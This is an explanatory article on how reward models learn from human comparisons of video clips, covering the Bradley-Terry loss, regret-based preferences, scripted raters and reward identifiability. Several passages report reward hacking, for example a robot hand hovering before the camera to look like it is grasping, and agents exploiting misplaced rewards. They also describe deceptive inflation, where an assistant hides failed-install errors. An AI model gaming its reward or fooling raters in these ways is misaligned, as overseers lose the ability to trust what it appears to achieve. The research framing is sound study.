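# What reward models learn from human comparisons of video trajectories

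## How does a model learn a reward from people comparing video clips?

Reward learning from comparisons trains a computer agent without requiring anyone to write its goal as a formula. People watch pairs of short videos of the agent and say which shows better behaviour. From their answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, and the agent then learns to behave in ways that earn high numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of the method that later work treats as standard, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. The method is now also used for language models, with people ranking written answers instead of videos, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this version as a standard part of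 training.

Such a network learns its rule for assigning rewards from a few hundred or a few thousand human choices, without anyone writing the rule down. The rule then shapes everything the agent learns to do, so it matters what the rule is, but this is harder to find out than whether the agent does well.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts) interacts with its environment in small time steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and responds with an action, such as a joystick move. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Future rewards usually count for a little less. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues reduced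 them by 1% per time step. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions.

Someone has to define the reward that an agent learns from. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out blocks, the game's points are enough. For a standard simulated walking robot, Yu and colleagues describe a reward that adds terms for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors the reward should be. A formula that only roughly captures the goal can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent collects high reward through behaviour that people did not want.

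A rater comparing clips only has to recognise better behaviour on sight, and does not need to be able to define or demonstrate it.

### The training loop

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. In the general case, the reward model takes an observation and an action and outputs a predicted reward. The policy acts, people compare video clips, and the reward model is fitted to their comparisons, all at the same time.

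The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its policy to get higher predicted reward. Benchmark tasks also have a true reward, written by the task's designers, but the learner never receives it. The researchers use it afterwards to check how well the agent has done.

Meanwhile, a program cuts short clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a rater in pairs. The clips last about 1.7 seconds (25 time steps) on Atari and 1.5 seconds for the robots. The rater can pick either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". Contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per pair.

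The answers go into a database, and the reward model keeps training on that database as it grows. Its predictions therefore change while the agent is learning from them. This makes learning harder, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms with a record of coping with a changing reward. They kept collecting comparisons during training because a better agent gets into situations that no early clip contained. A quarter of the robot comparisons came from an untrained policy with random initial settings, and the team collected the rest at a falling rate as the agent improved. When they collected every label at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised that part could behave bizarrely.

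### From choices to numbers

The reward model has to output a number for every time step, yet raters supply only choices between whole clips. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It is a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, and it works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here the rating of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards within it. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, $\hat r$ for the reward model, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is

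$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, as dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator shows. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in the first clip and 2 in the second, the difference is 1, and the probability that the first clip is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability.

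Training then adjusts the network so that its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big( m\log p + (1-m)\log(1-p) \big),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip of a pair, and $m$ records the answer. It is 1 if the rater picked the first clip and 0 if the rater picked the second. In the worked case, picking the first clip costs $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, while the opposite answer would cost about 1.31 and would push the two sums towards each other, or past each other. For a tie, $m$ is one half, so the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. A "can't tell" never enters the database.

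Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make occasional mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The probability in the example becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 0.71. The change has a larger effect when the clips' summed rewards are far apart. Under the original formula, an answer that contradicts a difference of 10 in summed reward adds about 10 to the loss, and a few such mistakes could distort the whole fit. With the change, no predicted probability falls below 0.05, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

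A rater compares whole clips and does not indicate which moment decided the choice. If a clip shows the ball hitting a block, the network can assign credit to the ball's approach, the hit itself, or something else on the screen that tends to accompany hits. Only patterns that recur across many pairs narrow this down. The formula also weights all moments of a clip equally, which assumes that raters do not care when in the clip a good thing happens. The researchers note that discounting within the clip would have been just as reasonable.

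### What the network receives

For Atari, the reward model takes the same input as the policy, a stack of the latest four images, each 84 by 84 pixels. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which used the same standard preprocessing, describes the images as greyscale. That makes 28,224 brightness values per time step. The stack matters because it shows which way the ball in Breakout is moving, which a single image does not. The values pass through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the images, and then through a layer of 64 units, to produce one number, the reward. In these games the reward depends only on the four images, not on the action.

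The team also blacked out the score display in all seven games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Otherwise the network could have inferred the reward from the digits without learning anything about the gameplay.

In the robot tasks, however, the raters watched video while the reward model, a small network with two layers of 64 units, took numerical features from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty for large joint torques from the true reward because a viewer cannot see torques in a video. They also let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because ending them early would have given the agent a hint about the task that came from neither the raters nor the reward model.

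The program trained three reward models, together called an ensemble, each on its own random resample of the database. The agent's reward was the average of their normalised outputs. Before each round of questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had all three models predict the rater's choice for each pair, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This was meant to focus the rater's time on comparisons that the existing data had not settled. On some tasks, however, picking pairs at random worked better, and the researchers call their method a crude approximation.

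### How well it worked

Contractors made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, except Reacher and Cheetah, where an author made them. The team also ran the method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The researchers attributed this to having told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

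On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the results were more mixed. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat one trained on the game's score with a comparable algorithm. Random play seldom overtakes another car and so seldom earns points, but raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Each human-label curve, for robots and games, comes from a single run, while the others average three or five runs, so small gaps between human and synthetic labels are weak evidence of a real difference.

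The demonstration that made the method known had no true reward to check against. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons. This took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The company's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, using the robot's rotation, height and joint velocities, and judged the resulting flips less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. In these cases the researchers compared the clips themselves, so their answers were probably more consistent than a stranger's would have been.

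In the published version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions.

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks. Comparisons of single frames were much less informative than comparisons of clips, so matching the original results would have taken significantly more of them. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Very short clips save little time, since raters need a moment to understand what they are seeing, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in line with clip length. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict a clip's exact true total reward did much worse than one trained on which clip was better, probably because the totals vary so much in scale. On Atari,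 neither form of feedback was consistently better.

### Human raters and their stand-ins

Researchers now use programs in place of human raters for more than control conditions, and much of what they know about learned rewards rests on these synthetic labels. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this family of methods, that testing algorithms on people is too slow, and that nobody has access to the reward in a person's head to check the outcome against. A program that uses the true reward answers immediately, and researchers can then check the outcome against that same reward.

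Such a program is also unrealistically good at the job, so Lee and colleagues built worse ones. Their simulated raters sample answers from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula,

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)+\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)},$$

in which $r$ is now the true reward, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the clip. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the rater is: at 0 the answers are coin flips, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the better clip always wins. Take the clips with sums of 3 and 2 again. A perfect rater picks the first every time, while a rater with $\beta=1$ picks the second in about 27 cases out of 100. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 gives the end of the clip more weight, to imitate a forgetful viewer. Other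 variants skip pairs in which nothing good happens, call near-equal clips a tie, or flip one answer in ten. On robot tasks where the networks took state variables and no images, the leading algorithms coped fairly well with correct labels, ties and skips included, and often did poorly once some labels were wrong.

Scripted raters are still the norm. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the 2017 type of reward model, with preferences from a scripted rater and noise that alters 16% or 28% of them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that Muslimani and Taylor reviewed the field from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with human participants other than their authors. The review excluded work on language models, pure theory and papers that exist only as preprints, according to *Leveraging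 Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Using scripted labels instead of human ones may make little difference to the agent's final performance. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets, though on one walking task its score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared crowd workers with a synthetic labeller on standing, walking and running tasks and found that agents could perform similarly even when the two did not agree closely. But *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. Experiments with scripted labels have no human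 rater, so they can test whether a network recovers a reward that somebody has already written, but not whether it learns what a rater has in mind.

### What a good score leaves open

In the 2017 experiments, robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on the true reward than robots trained on it directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to give positive numbers to behaviour that usually comes before reward, which makes learning easier. If they are right, the agents did well partly because the reward model had learned something other than the true reward, so their success doesn't show that it had learned the tasks.

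*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why an agent's behaviour is weak evidence about its reward. An agent can fail even with the right reward, because the learning algorithm did not find the behaviour that the reward favours. It can also succeed with a wrong one. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the network ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so watching it reach A can't reveal the error. But if the way to A is blocked, the agent heads for C, the outcome the user likes least.

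Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on images of a small grid world by regression on the known reward, without raters. The model's computation was visibly different from the real rule, but agents trained with the model earned almost the same return as agents trained with the real reward.

A stricter test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using synthetic labels and a reward model that took state variables and actions as input. They varied how long the original agent trained while the comparisons were being gathered, from 1 million to 8 million time steps in total. More training made the original agent better and the new agents worse. They hypothesise that a skilled agent produces almost only clips of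 skilled running, so the reward model gets very little data on the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with. They conclude that if a reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy, and calling the result a learned reward is inaccurate. That seems fair if the reward is meant for reuse, but someone who wants one working robot in one fixed setting doesn't need the reward model after training.

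A robot can succeed at a task more often while also making a particular mistake more often. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a ready-made model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points.

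So the reward model needs examining in its own right, and this involves three separate questions. The first is which inputs affect its output. Altering parts of the observation and recording how the output changes can show this. In Breakout, for example, the output might depend on the pixels around the ball. The second is what the network represents internally. It might represent "the ball is about to hit a block", or it might only react to a bright spot in a certain region, and finding out requires examining the activations of its hidden units. The third is whether the reward matches what the raters intended, which requires knowing their intentions as well as studying the network. OpenAI reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A reward model could predict every choice of the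 raters who fell for this, and respond only to the hand and the object, but still give high reward when the robot has not grasped the object.

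## What do people judge when they compare two clips?

A rater answers a narrow question about a second or two of video, and the reward model learns what to reward only from those answers. At best, it learns the rater's judgement of what the clips show. That judgement can differ from the true reward and from what the same person would want after watching the whole task.

### What the 2017 raters had to go on

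Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, and to count only events they could see in it. The contractors were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. They also had a short guide to good and bad behaviour in each task, and they had to play each Atari game for five minutes before comparing clips from it.

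Some of these guides determined part of the reward's shape, although raters never saw a formula. In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target, and the researchers told raters to prefer a clip where the tip stayed at an intermediate distance over one where it was near for a while and far for a while. Suppose the distances are 0 and 2 in one two-step clip and 1 and 1 in another. If the reward is minus the distance, both clips total −2. Raters who follow this guidance prefer the steady clip, so to match them the reward model has to penalize large distances more than in proportion. Minus the squared distance does this, with totals of −4 for the first clip and −2 for the steady one.

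Human labels did well on Ant and Enduro because of judgements of this kind. Ant's hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the raters' comparisons. The Enduro guide asked raters to judge by cars passed, but they also gave credit for progress towards passing. The team had removed joint torques, which raters couldn't see, from the true reward, so some of the agreement between the raters and that reward came from the experiment's design.

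### Human and synthetic labels on nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, compared labels from people with labels from a program on nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a learned reward. The reward model received the usual stack of four greyscale images, with the score blacked out. In most runs, a program labelled the clips by comparing game scores, with an added penalty for the end of a game in every game except Pong. In the human runs, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning judged the clips only by the visible outcome. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours' work at the team's rate of 750 an hour.

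Human labels produced the better agent only in Beamrider, probably because the raters' choices gave the agent useful hints along the way. They produced a clearly worse agent in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where points are rare. In the other five games (Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Qbert and Seaquest), the two agents did about equally well.

So the human advantage in Enduro had disappeared, probably because of the newer learning algorithm. With synthetic labels and no demonstrations, that algorithm scored about 1,600, while Ibarz and colleagues' table shows 0 for the 2017 algorithm. The 2017 raters seem to have been helping an agent that could not discover overtaking by itself, and the newer algorithm explored well enough not to need that help.

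To see what the reward models had learned, the team froze a trained agent and its reward model, cut the agent's play into stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and plotted each stretch's learned reward against its true reward. The points lie on a straight line if the two rewards agree up to scale and a constant. Models trained on synthetic labels mostly came reasonably close to a straight line, especially over the longer stretches. The model trained on human labels also came reasonably close in Enduro. In Qbert and Hero, the human-label model missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the Qbert agent had covered one tile or two, but its rewards lined up well with the true rewards over 1,000 steps. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned and true rewards did not line up.

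The comparison is a little unfair to the human raters. The team plotted the best of several runs with synthetic labels but had only one run with human labels. The models in the synthetic runs had also learned from extra, automatically generated labels that marked the expert's clips as better. Still, the three failures have specific explanations and are not mainly due to chance.

In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score has no penalty for death, and the agent trained on the raters' answers became passive. The raters can't have wanted an agent that does very little. Each comparison may have been sincere and sensible, since dying is ordinarily bad play, but together they produced a poor reward. Labelling mistakes also contributed. The team observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among its human raters. When it added errors to synthetic labels,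 rates in that range did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. It remains unclear how much of the failure came from the raters' view of death and how much from mistakes.

In Pong and Breakout, the raters prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. The instructions may partly explain the raters' priority in Breakout, since the 2017 guide lists hitting the ball with the paddle before breaking the blocks, and the later contractors may have worked from a similar guide. They don't explain it in Pong, where the 2017 instructions were to look for balls knocked past a paddle.

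The raters also tried to help the agent explore. They preferred clips where it seemed to be heading in particular directions, and Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. This could happen because the raters meant "keep going", which is hard to express as a sum of rewards. If clips of the agent walking towards a door keep winning, the model gives the approach a positive reward. Unless walking away is penalised at least as much, the agent can earn more by approaching the door over and over than by going through it.

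### Rewards collected or decisions made

Researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the clips' partial returns, which are the sums of reward within each clip. A person who prefers the clip of the agent walking towards the door is judging something else, because the agent hasn't earned any reward yet. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

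Write $V^*(s)$ for the largest total reward that an agent could still collect from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_{\text{end}}$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The sum in the middle is the partial return. Regret also takes into account the prospects at the start and end of the clip. The probability of preferring a clip is again a logistic function, but this time of the difference in regret, favouring the clip with lower regret.

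Suppose a robot starts six steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it stands still for two steps. Both partial returns are −2, so a rater who judges by partial return is indifferent. The regrets differ because the robot ends four steps from the goal in the first clip and six in the second. Regret is $-6-(-2-4)=0$ for the first clip and $-6-(-2-6)=2$ for the second, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

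The two accounts can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces reward and the imminent crash has not yet done so, so the partial return account predicts that people will prefer the first clip. The regret account predicts that they will prefer the second, as most people surely would.

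Where chance is involved, the full definition of regret adds up how much each decision lowers the expected total reward. A sensible bet therefore has no regret even if it loses, while buying a foolish lottery ticket still counts as a mistake when the ticket wins. This assumes that people discount luck when they compare clips, but they may well prefer the lucky one. It also assumes that raters can recognise good play, which seems doubtful for a game like Qbert, where they may have had trouble following the clip at all.

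### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants saw a van driving around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, a coin added 1, a roadblock subtracted 1, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Participants first learned these values, expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who scored badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

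Both accounts were used to predict people's choices from the true reward. Random guessing gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, so the start and end of a clip affected their choices separately from the rewards inside it. The advantage of regret is clear but modest. A loss of 0.57 means that the model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return, so both accounts leave much of what influenced these raters unexplained.

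The researchers then fitted a reward to the human choices under each assumption. The reward was a weighted sum of features of each move, so no images were involved. With small training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret version led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return version. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret version usually still earned slightly more. The team had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return version's results, and without that batch, that version did worse than random driving.

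Knox and colleagues also proved that if people choose exactly by regret, and the data include every possible pair of clips infinitely often, then any reward that fits the choices perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward. This is because clips of optimal behaviour have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal clips rank highest and show which actions are best in each situation.

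Choices by partial return have no such guarantee. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. A rater who judges by partial return and never errs ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, but then the agent should take the safe option. The better choice therefore can't be determined from this rater's answers. Random errors would help, because how often the rater makes them depends on how far apart the rewards are.

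Another failure can occur whether or not raters make errors. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy when the agent can end the task early. In the robot example, adding 2 turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so the best policy is to never reach the goal.

Proofs of this kind concern ideal raters, and in practice regret is much harder to use than partial return. Computing regret under a candidate reward requires knowing the best possible behaviour under that reward, and the candidate changes with every training update. Knox and colleagues could approximate the best behaviour in a grid world, but doing so for complex tasks remains a research problem.

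### Mistaking advice for reward

Nearly everyone fits people's answers as if they judged clips by partial return. This often works well, although it should work badly if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation and tests it in small grid worlds with synthetic labels generated from regret.

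In both accounts, each step has a number, and the probability that a rater prefers one clip depends on the difference between the two clips' sums. Fitting a network to the comparisons therefore recovers whichever number the raters used. If they used regret, the network learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the robot example, the true reward is −1 for every move, but the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away.

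An agent that uses these numbers as its reward still reaches the goal. In every situation the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total picks the best action each time. Learning is easier than with the true reward, because each step is marked right or wrong at once and the agent doesn't have to work out distant consequences. In the 2023 experiments, agents learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one. This explanation fits the Enduro raters well, since they rewarded progress towards passing. It can't explain why robots trained on synthetic labels in 2017 did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, because the program that supplied those labels compared partial returns.

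The problem again comes from the constant. The comparisons fix the differences between 0, −1 and −2 but not their level, so a network could just as well learn 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. An agent that steps towards the goal and back again then gains 1 point per round trip, so it scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. With the original numbers, it loses 2 points per round trip. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned numbers as a reward with simply taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 training runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted the direction of the difference.

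Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for the extra steps, moved the number for the best action in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way. Tasks of fixed length avoid the problem. Christiano and colleagues made their tasks continuous for another reason, which may also have protected them from it.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

Researchers can also keep the formula and try to get people to judge the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game. Participants again learned the true reward beforehand.

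In one experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it but didn't tell people to use the number. This is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing the reward. In another, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. In a variant, they then judged clips from a different game, a spaceship game with different rewards. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

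| Change | Intended basis of judgement | Raters (changed / control) | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown beside clip | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number shown beside clip | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
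| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their own summary of results marks one case as a failure. People trained to judge by partial return did so, but the reward fitted to their choices led to worse driving than the reward fitted to the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. If that is right, training raters to follow the assumed formula can make the learned reward worse when their untrained judgements carry more information than judgements that fit the formula.

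The effect of regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. Training also had less room to increase agreement with regret, because even untrained raters' choices in that game matched regret more closely than the trained group's choices matched partial return.

The wording of the question had small effects that were not entirely predictable. In one version of the delivery game, tunnels send the van to a random exit, so a good decision can turn out badly. The researchers asked one group playing this version "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions, but not significantly towards the intended target. Each group had nine or ten people and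 the statistical tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual raters could affect the results a good deal. The 2017 instruction to count only visible events resembles the wording meant to encourage partial return, but nobody has shown how strongly it influenced those raters.

### When the view misleads

Partial return and regret both assume that raters know what happened in the clip. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated hand that fooled raters by hovering between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. These raters were right to prefer a real grasp, but they misperceived what the hand was doing.

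*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only observations of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. The learning algorithm wrongly treats these preferences as judgements of what really happened. With unlimited data and no randomness in the observations, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater, up to a constant, and the agent then maximises that.

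An example with invented numbers shows the effect on the hand. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and a rater who sees the hand in front of the object is 80% confident that it has a grip. The rater then values hovering at 0.8, although it is worth 0. Suppose also that the robot's real attempts succeed 70% of the time, that successes look just like hovering, and that failures are obvious. Real attempts are worth 0.7 on average, but the rater values them at only $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, so an agent trained on these judgements learns to hover.

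Let $J$ be the average true return of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate trajectories, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

If the policy that looks best has a lower $J$ than the policy that is best, but a $J_{\text{obs}}$ at least as high, people must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification" when the agent accepts a lower $J$ to make a good impression. Their examples are a software assistant that hides the error messages of a failed installation and one that clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs. The definitions don't require an intention to deceive, so a hand that hovers because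 hovering earned reward meets them.

The argument depends on raters not knowing the agent's habits. An ideal reasoner who knew that this robot always hovers would give the hovering hand no credit, and apparent return would equal true return on average. Real raters see clips one pair at a time and are unlikely to work this out quickly. The 2017 instructions covered some unseen events. Raters were to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one off the edge of the screen, and to treat a clip that might contain a frame of the agent dying as definitely bad. Such rules help only with gaps that the researchers have thought of.

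### When raters disagree

Little is known about how often two people disagree about the same pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human labels worked less well than synthetic ones on Atari partly because of mistakes, an uneven pace of labelling and inconsistency between contractors, but they did not measure the inconsistency. The mistake rates of 5% to 10% in the later Atari work don't show how often raters disagreed either. If the team used the game's score to identify mistakes, the rates would include choices by raters who deliberately valued something else.

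The clearer evidence comes from language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and others, who found that people applying the same written principles to a model's answers have a lot of discretion and often disagree. They also cite studies by Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training a system changed their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The Atari raters who tried to steer exploration may have been doing something similar.

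The standard loss function does not distinguish disagreement between raters from ties. If one rater prefers the first clip of a pair and another prefers the second, their answers add the same amount to the loss as two ties would. If half the raters like fast driving and half like careful driving, the trained reward model therefore scores the two equally, even though every rater cared about speed.

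## How much about the reward do comparisons determine?

Even if raters all agreed, saw everything that happens in a clip, and chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, by summed reward, their comparisons would reveal only the differences between clips' summed rewards. With unlimited comparisons, researchers would learn the exact probability $p$ of each preference, and the logarithm of the odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, would equal the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Researchers therefore cannot use comparisons to distinguish two reward functions that give the same difference for every pair of clips, even if those functions would lead an agent to behave quite differently.

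### A constant in every step

The added constant from the previous section is the simplest example. If every step earns $c$ more, the sums of two clips of $k$ steps both grow by $kc$, which cancels:

$$\Big(\sum_t r^1_t + kc\Big) - \Big(\sum_t r^2_t + kc\Big) = \sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t.$$

Christiano and colleagues recognised that their comparisons didn't determine the level of the reward, so they shifted the learned rewards to average zero. This convention is sensible, but the raters didn't choose it, and it can do harm if the agent can end an episode early. Suppose the comparisons fit a reward of 3 for each step of fast walking and 1 for each step of slow walking, and the robot does each half the time. The average is 2, so the shift changes the rewards to 1 for a fast step and -1 for a slow step. If a fall ends the episode, falling over immediately is the worst choice under the original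 rewards, but after the shift it is the best choice for a robot that can't yet walk fast.

The researchers replaced early endings in the robot tasks with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions. The reward model had to learn this penalty from the comparisons, along with the rest of the reward.

The constant doesn't affect which policy is best in a task that never ends, provided the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a bonus of $c$ per step adds $c/(1-\gamma) = 100c$ to the value of every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. If the agent can stop after ten steps, the bonus adds only about $9.6c$ to the value of a policy that stops then.

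Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant in principle, because it would no longer cancel. But raters would have to add up reward over time, which people may not do at all. It is hard to say how a rater should compare a clip of a robot standing still for one second with a clip of it standing still for two.

### Which moment gets the credit

The comparisons also don't fully determine how the reward is spread over a clip. Suppose an agent presses a button that lights a lamp, and on the next step reaches its goal by walking through a door. The true reward for these two steps is $(0, 1)$. If every clip contains both steps or neither, any pair of rewards that adds up to 1, such as $(1, 0)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$, fits the comparisons equally well.

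They stop being equivalent once an agent learns to press the button without going through the door. Ten presses then earn 10 under the first alternative and 5 under the second, but their true reward is 0. Going through the door once earns 1 in every case. An agent trained on $(1, 0)$ will stand at the button and press it repeatedly.

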